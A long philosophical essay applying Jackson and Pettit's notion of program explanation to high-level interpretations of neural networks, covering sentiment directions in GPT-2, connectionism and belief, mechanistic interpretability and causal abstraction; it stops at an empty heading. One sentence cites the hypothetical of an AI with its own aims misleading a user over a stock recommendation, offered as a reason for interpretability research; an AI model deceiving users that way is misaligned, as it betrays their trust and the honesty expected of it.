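# Program explanation and high-level interpretations of neural networks

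## Jackson and Pettit's argument of 1990

Program explanation is a form of causal explanation that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described in the late 1980s. A program explanation cites a property that does not itself produce the effect, but whose presence ensures that some more detailed property does. Jackson and Pettit wanted to know how everyday talk, psychology and the social sciences can explain anything causally if physics describes all the properties that produce effects. A similar question now comes up about neural networks, the computing systems behind language models.

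Suppose someone asks a language model whether a film review is positive or negative, and it answers "positive". Most people would explain the answer by saying that the model took the review to be positive. The model's developers can instead describe the computation in full. They know every *weight*, one of the numbers that training fixes and that the network then applies to every input. They can also read every *activation*, the number that a unit of the network computes for a given input. The weights and the input determine the activations, which determine how likely each possible answer is. No step in this arithmetic is labelled "takes the review to be positive". Is the everyday explanation then a causal one, or only a loose way of describing the arithmetic?

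The popular answer is an example of a *high-level interpretation*, a description of a network in terms of what it represents, believes, aims at or computes, rather than its weights and activations. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding its internal parts and how they interact. Such research is needed because having a network's weights and activations is far from understanding them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

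The film review is a real case. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment inside GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. The activations of a layer form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the researchers found a single direction in that space along which positive and negative words come apart. If *a* is the vector for one review and *d* is the direction, with length one, then the product *a·d* measures how far the vector points towards "positive". The researchers took a second review of the opposite sentiment, with vector *b*, and replaced *a* with

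*a* + (*b·d* − *a·d*) *d*

This replaces the one quantity and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers then let the network continue running. Setting part of a system to a chosen value from outside and observing what changes is called an *intervention*.

On short reviews that the researchers had built from a template, the best direction reversed the verdict every time. On phrases from real film reviews, it did so in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction. The best direction came from a procedure that trains the direction to make such swaps succeed. Directions found by simpler methods reversed only 12 to 17 percent of the verdicts on real reviews.

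The later paper *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) found that pushing activations along a sentiment direction shifted the model's preference between the two verdicts more than pushing them along any of the emotion or random directions tested. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a shared sentiment direction, but separates it from further structure that varies with how a text uses sentiment.

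Something inside these networks correlates with a review being positive, and changing it often changes the answer. This doesn't settle the question, because the researchers changed a set of activations. A sceptic can reply that those activations alone caused the answer, and that "took the review to be positive" adds nothing to the explanation. Jackson and Pettit faced the same objection about pegs, flasks and minds.

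### The problem

Jackson and Pettit first put forward the idea of program explanation in 1988, in *Functionalism and Broad Content*. The article discusses beliefs whose content depends partly on how things are outside the believer, and what such beliefs mean for functionalism, the theory that mental states are what they are because of their causal roles. These beliefs also raise a puzzle, because if what happens inside a person is enough to move the person's arm, it is hard to see how content that depends on things outside the person could help to explain the movement. Two years later Jackson and Pettit, then colleagues at the Australian National University, gave the idea a general form in "Program Explanation: A General Perspective", a short article in the journal *Analysis*.

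The argument of 1990 rests on three background assumptions. One concerns explanation: anyone who explains an event causally has to point to a *causally relevant* property of whatever they cite as the cause. Naming the object is not enough. "It was the peg" hardly explains why a peg stuck in a hole, while "it was the squareness of the peg" might. Another is that a property can be relevant by being *causally efficacious*, which means that the effect occurs, at least in part, in virtue of that property. The remaining assumption gives conditions under which a property is not efficacious. Let *e* be the effect and *F* the property that someone cites to explain it. *F* is not efficacious in producing *e* if there is a distinct property *G* for which all of the following hold:

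1. *F* is efficacious in producing *e* only if *G* is efficacious in producing it.
2. The instance of *F* does not help to produce the instance of *G* in the way that the instance of *G*, if *G* is efficacious, helps to produce *e*. In other words, *F* and *G* are not successive steps in one causal chain.
3. The instance of *F* does not combine with the instance of *G* to help produce *e*. In other words, they are not joint causes.

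Requiring all three conditions keeps the argument from denying efficacy to ordinary causes. Striking a match lights a fire only if the heat of the match head does, but the striking is still efficacious because it produces the heat and so is an earlier step in the causal chain. A spark lights a fire only if oxygen plays its part too, but both are efficacious because they work together. A property meets all three conditions when its efficacy depends on that of another property, which it neither helps produce nor works together with to bring about the effect.

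A square peg that does not fit through a round hole is a case of this kind. Suppose the hole's diameter equals the side of the peg's square cross-section. The diagonal of the square is about 1.41 times its side, so each corner extends past the edge of the hole by about a fifth of the side, and the peg sticks. Its squareness could block it only if the impenetrability of the material where the corners meet the board also blocked it, since a square peg of smoke would pass. The squareness does not bring about this impenetrability as an earlier event brings about a later one, and it does not add to the resistance at the corners. All three conditions hold, so the squareness is not efficacious, even though "the peg stuck because it was square" sounds like a good explanation.

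So far there is no paradox. One arises with a fourth assumption, which many people would grant without noticing it: that a property can be causally relevant to an effect only by being efficacious in producing it. The squareness of the peg then becomes irrelevant to its sticking. And the trouble does not stop at squareness, because the impenetrability of the corners depends in its turn on forces between molecules, and those depend on properties of electrons and nuclei. At each stage the more detailed property plays the part of *G* and the less detailed one loses its claim. The descent ends only where there is nothing more detailed to descend to, in basic physics. (If physics has no bottom level, it never ends, and then no property is efficacious at all.)

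Together, the four assumptions therefore imply that only basic physics gives causal explanations. Engineers who cite the shape of a part, biologists who cite the thickness of a shell, and people who explain an action by a belief would not be explaining causally. Jackson and Pettit find this unbelievable. Later critics have tried to avoid the conclusion by weakening the conditions on efficacy, but Jackson and Pettit keep the three background assumptions and give up the fourth. They must then explain how a property can be causally relevant to an effect that it does not help to produce.

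### The solution

Their account begins with a piece of uranium that emits radiation over some period because some of its atoms are decaying. The property in this explanation is a very general one, that of having some atoms or other that decay. The radiation is produced by the decay of particular atoms, not by this general property. Yet the general property helps explain the radiation, while the colour of the sample does not. Its presence ensures that an efficacious property is also present, because if some atoms or other are decaying, then particular atoms must be decaying, and their decay is sufficient in the circumstances for radiation.

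The example of boiling water introduces probability. Someone heats water in a closed flask until it boils, and the flask cracks because the water is boiling. The property that produces the crack, however, belongs to one molecule, or a small group of molecules, that hits a particular bond in the glass with enough momentum to break it. The water's temperature depends on the average energy of its molecules, which doesn't determine the momentum or position of any one of them. Conceivably, no molecule would hit hard enough in the right place. But a gram of water contains more than 10²² molecules, and when all the water is boiling, it is almost certain that one will.

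Jackson and Pettit say that in such cases the higher-level property *programs for* the effect. They take the metaphor from computing. A computer program ensures that certain things happen, although all the work of making them happen goes on in the machinery. In the same way the boiling of the water ensures, or comes close to ensuring, that a suitable molecular collision takes place, and through the collision it ensures a crack. In symbols that the article itself does without, if *H* is the higher-level property, then

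P(some property efficacious for the effect is present | *H* is present, in the circumstances) ≈ 1

High probability is enough, since requiring strict certainty would rule out the flask example. *H* also programs for an effect under a certain description. The boiling makes it nearly certain that the flask will crack, but leaves open where the crack will start and exactly when.

An explanation that cites such a property is a *program explanation*, while one that cites the efficacious properties that produced the event is a *process explanation*. A higher-level property's *realizer* is the more detailed property by which it is present in a given case. For example, the decay of these particular atoms is the realizer of some atoms or other decaying. In a later paper, *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit defines programming in terms of realizers. A higher-level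 property programs for an effect if its actual realizer at any lower level gives rise to a realizer of the effect, and if any other possible realizer at that level would have done so too. Read strictly, "any" demands more than the high probability required in 1990, since a boiling flask in which no molecule happens to strike hard enough to crack the glass would be a counterexample. Pettit offers the definition as an intuitive one.

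A person can give a program explanation without knowing the realizer. A cook who says that a jar cracked because the water in it was boiling may never have heard of molecules, and even a physicist could not identify the molecule responsible. Their explanation is correct provided that there was some efficacious property and that the boiling made its presence nearly certain. This also makes program explanations easy to offer too soon, because a speaker can claim that a property programs for an effect without being able to show that such an efficacious property exists.

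### Why the detailed story does not replace the general one

Jackson and Pettit argue that program explanations are not just stopgaps until a process explanation is found, because the two carry different information. A process explanation describes the actual causal history of an event, while a program explanation describes how that history might have gone. Someone who learns that atoms *a*, *b* and *c* decayed and gave off the radiation knows what happened in this sample, but does not learn from that alone that the sample would still have given off radiation if other atoms had decayed instead. Someone who knows only that some atoms or other were decaying does know this, but not which atoms they were.

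Suppose an investigator could trace the flask's crack to a single molecule. Removing that molecule beforehand would almost certainly not have saved the flask, because another would soon have struck in its place, but turning down the heat would have. An investigator who knew only the molecule's path would have an accurate history of the crack but would not know how to keep the next flask from cracking.

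With a complete physics, a physicist could in principle supply the missing information by working out, case by case, what would have happened if other molecules had been in other places. The result would be a long list of possible histories that all end in a crack. To say what those histories have in common, the physicist would have to mention that the water was boiling, which is the program explanation again. Whether to use the physical explanation or the program explanation depends on what one wants to know, and for many purposes a person will want both.

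Jackson and Pettit make an exception for the fragile glass. Saying that a glass broke when it fell because it was fragile has the form of a program explanation. Fragility is the property of having some property or other that makes a thing break when knocked, and its presence ensures that such a property is there, in this case a certain molecular structure. But here the process explanation normally replaces the program explanation. Someone who knows the structure and how it gave way under the blow learns almost nothing from hearing that the glass was fragile.

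Explaining a breakage by fragility gives almost no information about other possible histories, because the definition of fragility already mentions breaking. It is true by definition that if the glass had had a different structure of the kind that makes things break when knocked, it would still have broken when knocked. In contrast, learning that other atoms or molecules would have had the same effect tells us a fact about uranium or boiling water. The explanation by fragility does rule out some possibilities, such as that the glass broke only because someone had hit it with a hammer, but it is useful mainly while the structure is unknown. The same limitation applies to any property that people define by the effect they want to explain with it, and such properties are easy to invent for a neural network.

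### Why deny that higher-level properties do the work?

Jackson and Pettit reject a simpler reply to the original problem, that fragility, squareness and boiling are efficacious alongside their realizers. This reply would remove the need for a second way of being relevant. They have two reasons for rejecting it, and the glass example illustrates both.

One reason is that the realizer *screens off* the higher-level property. Suppose we already know the molecular structure of the glass and the force of the knock. Being told in addition that the glass is fragile does not alter the probability that it breaks:

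P(breaks | structure, knock, fragile) = P(breaks | structure, knock)

The reverse does not hold in general. If we know only that the glass is fragile, learning its exact structure may well change our estimate, because some fragile structures withstand a given knock better than others. Whatever fragility contributes seems to be already present in the structure. This is only suggestive on its own, because probabilities can show that a piece of information is redundant, but concluding that the property plays no causal role takes a further step.

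The other reason is a regress. Suppose fragility is efficacious because the structure that realizes it is. Now define *meta-fragility* as the property of having some property that makes a thing fragile. The glass has this property too, by way of the same structure. If efficacy passes from the structure to fragility, nothing seems to stop it from passing to meta-fragility, then to meta-meta-fragility, and so on without end. Infinitely many efficacious properties would then help to break a single glass. Anyone who counts fragility as efficacious but not the others needs some further reason, because every property in the series has an efficacious realizer. On Jackson and Pettit's account the series is harmless, because all of its members may program for the breakage while only the structure produces it.

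Read literally, this still makes only the properties of basic physics efficacious, which is a problem for anyone whose process explanations stop at a higher level. Molecular structure, for example, is itself a higher-level property relative to particle physics. In a footnote, Jackson and Pettit allow for this by making the distinction between program and process explanation relative to a chosen level. One treats the properties at that level as efficacious and asks whether a higher-level property ensures that a suitable one among them is present. In *Structural Explanation and Social Theory* (1992), Jackson and Pettit use the relative version for explanations in social science. It lets one say, for instance, that a rise in unemployment programs for a rise in crime, and count the circumstances and decisions of particular people as the efficacious properties, without first reducing those people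 to particles. Explanations of neural networks need the same allowance. A chip computes activations by moving electric charge, so activations are themselves above the level of basic physics and can be called a network's efficacious properties only relative to a level.

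## The case for treating high-level interpretations as program explanations

If activations count as a neural network's efficacious properties, a belief could still be causally relevant to the network's output by programming for it. This assumes that a network can have beliefs, which philosophers were already arguing about when Jackson and Pettit published their article.

### Beliefs without separate parts

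*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) discusses *connectionism*, the approach in cognitive science that models thinking with networks of simple connected units. It argues that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then *eliminativism*, the view that there are no beliefs, is true. Beliefs would then turn out not to exist, just like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The paper leaves open whether memory does work that way.

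On their account, everyday psychology treats each belief as a separate state with its own content, and a belief can cause something on one occasion and do nothing on another. In their example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. People assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, and that he may have used only the one about the hotel.

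Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network in which they could find nothing of this kind. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned to judge sixteen sentences, ten true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). Each sentence entered the network as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalized to sentences outside the training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

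Every answer from this network draws on many weights and hidden units, and each weight helps to store many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs and fur played a causal role in a particular answer. They also trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Network B differed from Network A in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra sentence, whereas in older models of memory a researcher could have pointed to the part that stored it. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others, but in terms of weights and units these networks have no common feature that a scientific law could mention.

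*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, but denies that it shows everyday psychology to be false. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary picture of medium-sized objects either, and we shouldn't conclude from that that there are no tables.

In *Dealing in Futures*, the philosopher Andy Clark objects to the search for a separate inner part for each belief. Clark argues that to say someone believes something is to comment on a whole body of skills and possible responses. Many inner systems may support these skills, each handling a fragment of the task that everyday psychology has no name for. So the failure to find one inner item per belief is not evidence against beliefs. Clark takes a similar position in an earlier book, *Associative Engines*. Christopher D. Green, who reviewed it, considers its most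 interesting feature to be Clark's refusal to conclude from connectionism that we should give up talk of beliefs and desires.

### Can programming rescue the beliefs?

Clark's reply explains how a creature could have beliefs without a separate inner state for each one, but it is less informative about how such a belief could causally explain a particular answer. Jackson and Pettit's account helps here. Suppose the higher-level property is storing the information that dogs have fur. If a network has this property, that ensures that some arrangement of its weights leads to a high output when it receives the sentence "Dogs have fur". The arrangement differs between Networks A and B, just as the decaying atoms differ between two pieces of uranium. The lack of a common feature at the level of weights is therefore no objection, since program explanations are most useful where the realizers vary.

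Ramsey and colleagues credit Ned Block and Frank Jackson with suggesting something like the objection that a long-standing belief might be a network's *disposition* to produce a certain pattern of activations when it receives the relevant sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions last long enough to be beliefs but are not separate from one another, because they all depend on the same weights. If Clouseau's memory were a network of this kind, nobody could say that the disposition about the hotel helped produce his conclusion while the one about the train did not.

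This answer also causes trouble for the appeal to programming. Clouseau has both beliefs, and given his other beliefs, either one would make his conclusion very likely. To say that only the hotel belief programmed for the conclusion, one has to say that its realizer produced the conclusion and the other belief's realizer did not. If the same weights realize both beliefs, the realizers do not differ in this way. The appeal to programming therefore preserves the idea that beliefs can be causally relevant in such a network, but not the assumption that there is always a fact about which belief explained the conclusion. A defender could give up that assumption for some networks, or look for a difference in the activations when Clouseau drew his conclusion.

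Another weakness is specific to Network A, which can only accept or reject sentences. Saying that it stores the information that dogs have fur means little more than saying that it outputs a high number for "Dogs have fur". Explaining the output by the stored information is like explaining why a glass broke by saying that it was fragile. The explanation would be more informative if the same belief also appeared in other behaviour, such as advice about allergies or a description of a wet dog. Language models can do such things, so they are a better case for the program account than Network A, the original example in the dispute.

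They are also a harder case for Ramsey and colleagues, who concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden but separate encoding in networks like theirs. The sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia is a candidate for such an encoding, at least for one narrow kind of judgement. Ramsey and colleagues argue against identifying beliefs with patterns of activation on the grounds that you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a pattern of activation is there only while the network processes the relevant input. But taking a particular review to be positive is a passing judgement, so this argument does not rule out that a pattern of activation realizes it.

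### An example with two activations

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what the program account requires. Suppose that one layer has just two activations, *x* and *y*, and that the network outputs "positive" when

0.6*x* + 0.8*y* > 1

and "negative" otherwise. Call the states that satisfy this condition the *positive region*. The state (1, 1) scores 1.4 and the state (2, 0) scores 1.2, so both lie in the region and both lead to "positive". The state (1, 0) scores only 0.6 and leads to "negative".

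Suppose the layer is in the state (1, 1). This state is the realizer, which is enough to produce the output and screens off the region as the structure of the glass screens off its fragility. Being in the region still programs for the output, because any other state in the region would also have led to "positive". Citing the region also gives information that citing (1, 1) alone does not, since someone who knows only that the layer was in that state cannot tell whether (2, 0) would have changed the output.

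If the network instead output "positive" whenever *x* is greater than 0.9, regardless of *y*, the layer and the region would stay the same, and only the later part of the network would be different.

| State (*x*, *y*) | 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* | In the positive region? | Output under the original rule | Output under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | yes | positive | positive |
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | yes | positive | positive |
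| (1, 0) | 0.6 | no | negative | positive |
| (0, 2) | 1.6 | yes | positive | negative |

The state (0, 2) has the highest score of the four and now leads to "negative". Being in the region no longer ensures the output, so it no longer programs for that output. A researcher who recorded *x* and *y* could still work out exactly when the layer was in the region. A property can therefore be readable from a network's activations without programming for anything the network does.

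The change of rule also shows that the original explanation was not empty in the way the explanation by fragility is. The region is defined only in terms of *x* and *y*, so whether the output follows it depends on the network, and under the new rule it no longer does. If a researcher instead defined the region as "whatever states lead to 'positive'", being in it would program for the output under either rule and explain almost nothing.

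The swap used in the sentiment experiments can give misleading results in a network with the new rule. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has length one, so the score is the quantity *a·d* from those experiments. Giving the state (1, 1) the score of (1, 0) moves it to (0.52, 0.36), and the output changes to "negative" under both rules. Giving (2, 0) that same score moves it to (1.64, −0.48), which changes the output under the original rule but not under the new one, because *x* is still above 0.9. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence that the region programs for the output. A success rate well below 100 percent, like the one on real film reviews, could mean that the network uses something that only partly overlaps with the property the researcher has in mind.

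Even under the original rule, the example does not yet justify the words "took the review to be positive". The region must also be connected with positive reviews, and calling the state a judgement may require more than that.

### Starting from what the system does

Recent defenders of belief talk about language models usually start instead with the question of whether the models have mental states. They reach a conclusion close to that of the program account, but on different grounds. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that when you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the capital is Paris. From these they infer further mental states, on the grounds that whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it,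 whoever knows something believes it, and answering is an action, which involves intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever object to starting from the details of the computation instead. Critics often describe a language model as "just" a system for completing text. They reply that this is like calling a van Gogh just pigment suspended in oil. The description is true, but "just" needs its own argument. A more careful critic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that the critic begs the question by leaving understanding out of the things to be explained.

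Someone who accepts Jackson and Pettit's account can even grant the critic's added premise that the weights and activations fully account for every output, as a process explanation. It would still not follow that beliefs are causally irrelevant, just as a complete history of the molecules does not make the boiling of the water irrelevant to the cracking of the flask.

Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as strong evidence of a mind, but they stress that they are not functionalists, since they don't claim that having a mind consists in behaving a certain way. Someone who sees Jones standing over a corpse with a knife has good evidence that Jones is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent does not weaken it. The strength of the evidence for a mind depends largely on how good people are at detecting minds. Cappelen and Dever put the success rate well above 99 percent, on the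 grounds that we hardly ever mistake a person for a mindless thing or a refrigerator for a thinker.

That track record seems a shaky basis for judging language models. It comes almost entirely from people, animals and household objects, none of which is a machine trained on an enormous amount of human writing. If people succeed by recognising other living things, that success is weak evidence that they can judge a chatbot. Cappelen and Dever reply that we also ascribe minds to fictional creatures with bodies quite unlike ours, which suggests that we don't go by the type of body. But we judge those creatures largely by what they say, and a sceptic would expect fluent speech from a system trained on text, whether or not it has a mind.

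Their view of mechanistic interpretability is more relevant to the example with two activations. They argue that finding a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing how a model thinks. It is not sufficient because the researcher supplies the label. In one method, researchers find the image that makes a unit respond most strongly and, if it looks like a dog's snout, call the unit a snout detector. But the image is only a pattern of pixels, and something else has to make it a picture of a snout. Similarly, nothing in the condition on *x* and *y* justifies the name "positive region".

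To argue that a mechanism is not necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker who forms sentences with quick rules of thumb, while a separate part of the brain stores the real grammar and occasionally corrects those rules. Someone who examined the speaker's brain during a conversation would find only the rules of thumb in use, yet the speaker is following the grammar. The corrections could just as well come from a linguist or other speakers. So whether someone is following a rule can depend partly on facts outside their head. The beliefs that Jackson and Pettit discussed in 1988 can also depend partly on such facts.

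Cappelen and Dever also hold that the answers to their questions don't depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings. This may be defensible for the general question of whether ChatGPT has beliefs, but it is less plausible for the claim that a particular belief explains a particular answer. In the states (1, 1) and (2, 0), the little network behaves the same under both rules, though the positive region programs for the output under only one of them. An observer who saw only those states would have to look inside the network or try more cases to tell the rules apart.

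### When a rival causal story is a real rival

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more modest position. They use *inflationism* for the view that at least some ascriptions of mental states to language models are correct, and *deflationism* for the denial of that view. They start from the idea that someone who had exchanged letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime could infer that there was a mind behind the letters without seeing the pen-pal. They take this to justify ascribing a mind by default, until someone gives a good reason not to. They examine two kinds of reason that deflationists have offered.

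One objection is that a model's abilities break down too easily. If a student who seems good at arithmetic performs at chance on other teachers' tests, a tutor will suspect that the student has memorised answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but warn that a failure may have another explanation. For example, language models were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

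On the program account, programming requires near certainty, so frequent failures like these show either that the property is absent or that the explanation holds in fewer circumstances than its author thought. For example, "It knows how to count letters" might be a good explanation when the model receives letters one at a time, but a bad one otherwise.

The other reason deflationists give is a different causal explanation of the model's behavior, which they offer in place of the one that mentions beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither this strategy nor the appeal to breakdowns refutes all talk of mental states in language models, and that both tend to beg the question against inflationism. They think we can ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to these models, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way, but they urge much more caution about conscious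 experience.

Jackson and Pettit's distinction helps to sort these rival explanations. An explanation in terms of weights and activations is a process explanation, and it can be true together with a program explanation of the same output. Other explanations do compete. Suppose that in the little network *x* tracks how often a review contains the word "great", and that the network follows the new rule. An enthusiastic review without that word could put the layer in the state (0, 2), and the network would call it negative. Then "it answered 'positive' because the review said 'great'" is correct, and "it answered 'positive' because it took the review to be positive" is wrong. The correct explanation is also a program explanation, since many different values of *x* are above 0.9. The appeal to a belief fails here because there is a better explanation of the same type. A deflationist who only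 points to the arithmetic has not yet offered a competing explanation.

A good program explanation also does not automatically give the system's *reason* for what it did. If an automated system refuses someone a loan, that person may want an explanation in terms of what the system believed and aimed at, because people understand explanations of that kind, and will also want it to fit how the system actually reached its decision. "It took you to be heavily in debt" could satisfy both wishes if being in the corresponding state programs for a refusal. But a person's reason for doing something is what they think counts in favour of doing it. A peg's squareness programs for its sticking, but the peg has no reason for sticking. Cappelen and Dever connect reasons with speech, taking reasons to be considerations that we can state in favour of our actions. A language model can at least produce such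 statements when a user challenges its answer, while a network whose only output is a credit score cannot.

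## Two rival views: mechanisms and high-level causes

To explain a model's output by a belief that programs for it, one has to accept that the belief doesn't itself produce the output and that citing the belief can explain the output anyway. *Mechanists* question the second claim, because they doubt that anyone has explained an output without showing how the network's parts produce it. *Interventionists* reject the first. They hold that high-level states are causes in the full sense, because changing them changes the output. Most of them write about how to study neural networks, not about Jackson and Pettit's 1990 argument, but both positions bear directly on it.

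### Explaining by parts and activities

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains some phenomenon. In a neural network, the entities might be units, layers or groups of units. Their activities are the operations they perform on the numbers they receive, and their organisation is the pattern of connections between them. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how researchers find such a mechanism. They break the network's behaviour into simpler tasks, assign each to some part of the network, and sometimes rebuild the parts to see whether they reproduce the behaviour.

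Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found that a group of connected units in its first five layers detects curves. The group involves about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can explain how it works. Early units respond to simple striped patterns, later units combine these into lines and rough curves, and still later units combine those into curves. The researchers used artificial images to check that the units respond to curves in general, not just to certain curved objects. One of them then used this description to set the weights of an empty network by hand, and that network responded to the same images much as the original did.

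Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this approach into a definition. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

1. *Model-level*: it explains the network itself, not a larger system that also includes, for example, a search tool.
2. *Ontic*: it cites things that really exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
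3. *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows the process step by step from cause to effect and leaves no gaps.
4. *Falsifiable*: evidence could show that it is wrong.

High-level interpretations have trouble meeting one of these demands, the demand for an unbroken series of steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explaining a cube's heaviness by the tungsten atoms it consists of fails this condition, even though the atoms are real. The case of the cracked flask seems similar, since "the water was boiling" is true and useful but leaves out everything between the boiling and the crack. Likewise, "it took the review to be positive" leaves out everything between the review and the answer.

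Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. A high-level interpretation could predict every output correctly and still describe a process the network doesn't carry out.

### Why safety is said to need mechanisms

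Developers can't test a network on every possible input, so they need another way to predict what it will do with untested ones. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a written label such as "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Identifying the label as the part of the image that influenced the answer did not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. The researchers could explain the error once they found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and text. A system with a similar weakness would be dangerous if an airport used it to scan for weapons.

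Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an AI might be trying to mislead its user. If an AI that may have its own aims recommends a stock, its past successes are a poor reason to trust it. The user would want to know what led to this recommendation.

These are good reasons to look inside a network, but the CLIP case favours mechanisms over high-level interpretations less clearly than it may seem to. The mistake was predictable from a description of what certain units respond to, together with the knowledge that CLIP contains such units. That description is itself high-level, and readers can understand it without following the arithmetic that makes the units respond as they do.

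### Sketches and levels

To a mechanist, a high-level account that names no parts is at best an incomplete mechanistic explanation. Rabiza discusses the philosopher Carl Craver's strict standard, which requires a mechanistic explanation to specify every causally relevant part and operation, without gaps or placeholders. "The belief that the review is positive" looks like a placeholder, since it refers to whatever plays a certain role without identifying it. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver call an account a *mechanism sketch* if it describes what a system's components do but omits some of the structural details.

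Applied strictly, this standard also counts against the mechanists' own work. An explanation in terms of activations omits the hardware that implements them, and Rabiza accepts that it too is a sketch. But Rabiza thinks such sketches are enough for explaining AI, because people who want to evaluate or improve a network seldom need the physical details. Explanations in any science stop at components that its practitioners find unproblematic. Jackson and Pettit allowed for much the same thing when they let the distinction between program and process explanation depend on a chosen level.

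These authors do not insist on explanations at the level of individual weights either. In response to the worry that nobody could examine the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 one by one, Kästner and Crook say that relatively abstract descriptions will often be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a record of everything the network computes for a given input is always available as an explanation, but they consider it a poor one in most cases because it is neither short nor illuminating. They want the algorithm instead. Their definition excludes *propositional interpretability*, which describes a system by attitudes such as believing or wanting something, but they think this approach could well be useful in practice or as a starting point for mechanistic work.

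Williams and colleagues go further and say that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic. A neuron's firing can be a simple activity within one mechanism and can also be explained by a lower-level mechanism of opening and closing ion channels.

A belief could therefore appear in a mechanistic explanation if someone located the corresponding state in the network and traced how it arises and what it does. Mechanists disagree with Jackson and Pettit about whether citing the belief explains anything before that work is done. For Jackson and Pettit, a property can explain an effect if it ensures that some cause of the effect is present, even if nobody knows what the cause is. A mechanist will ask why the property ensures this, and will regard the answer as the real explanation.

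Mechanists can also answer the claim that a program explanation carries information that a process explanation lacks. Jackson and Pettit compared the boiling of the water with the path of a single molecule, which is the history of one event. The account of how InceptionV1 detects curves also applies to images that the network has never received, so it too carries information about what would have happened in other cases.

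This seems to me the mechanists' best argument, but the account is general because it mentions lines and rough curves. Many patterns of activation can register a line, and the account works because any of them would lead to the next step. Each step therefore looks like a small program explanation. Mechanists contribute the requirement that someone establish how the steps connect.

### Causes at a high level

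Interventionists start from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, which *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman 2022) applies to AI. On this account, a variable *x* causes *y* if intervening to change *x* would also change *y*. To explain why *y* has its actual value, one gives the actual value of *x* and a general rule that connects changes in *x* with changes in *y*. The rule must also be right about at least one other case, in which *y* would have been different. The variable *x* need not be a property of basic physics, or even an activation.

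*Causal abstraction* applies this idea to systems that can be described at several levels. It holds when a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of matching interventions on a more detailed one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) turned it into a method in which researchers write down a high-level causal model of a task, look for parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and intervene on those parts to test the match. Standard benchmarks for such methods now exist, but *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that large-scale tests still require researchers to build a special dataset of counterfactual cases.

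Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the formal condition. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Let *L* be the detailed model, in this case the network, and *H* the simpler one. A map *τ* translates states of *L* into states of *H*. It usually discards detail, so many low-level states can correspond to the same high-level state. Another map, *ω*, translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. For every low-level intervention *i* that *ω* covers, the following must hold:

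*τ*(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after *ω*(*i*))

"Run" means the values of all the variables once the model has finished computing. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simpler model and run that model. Both procedures must give the same result.

### An interchange worked out by hand

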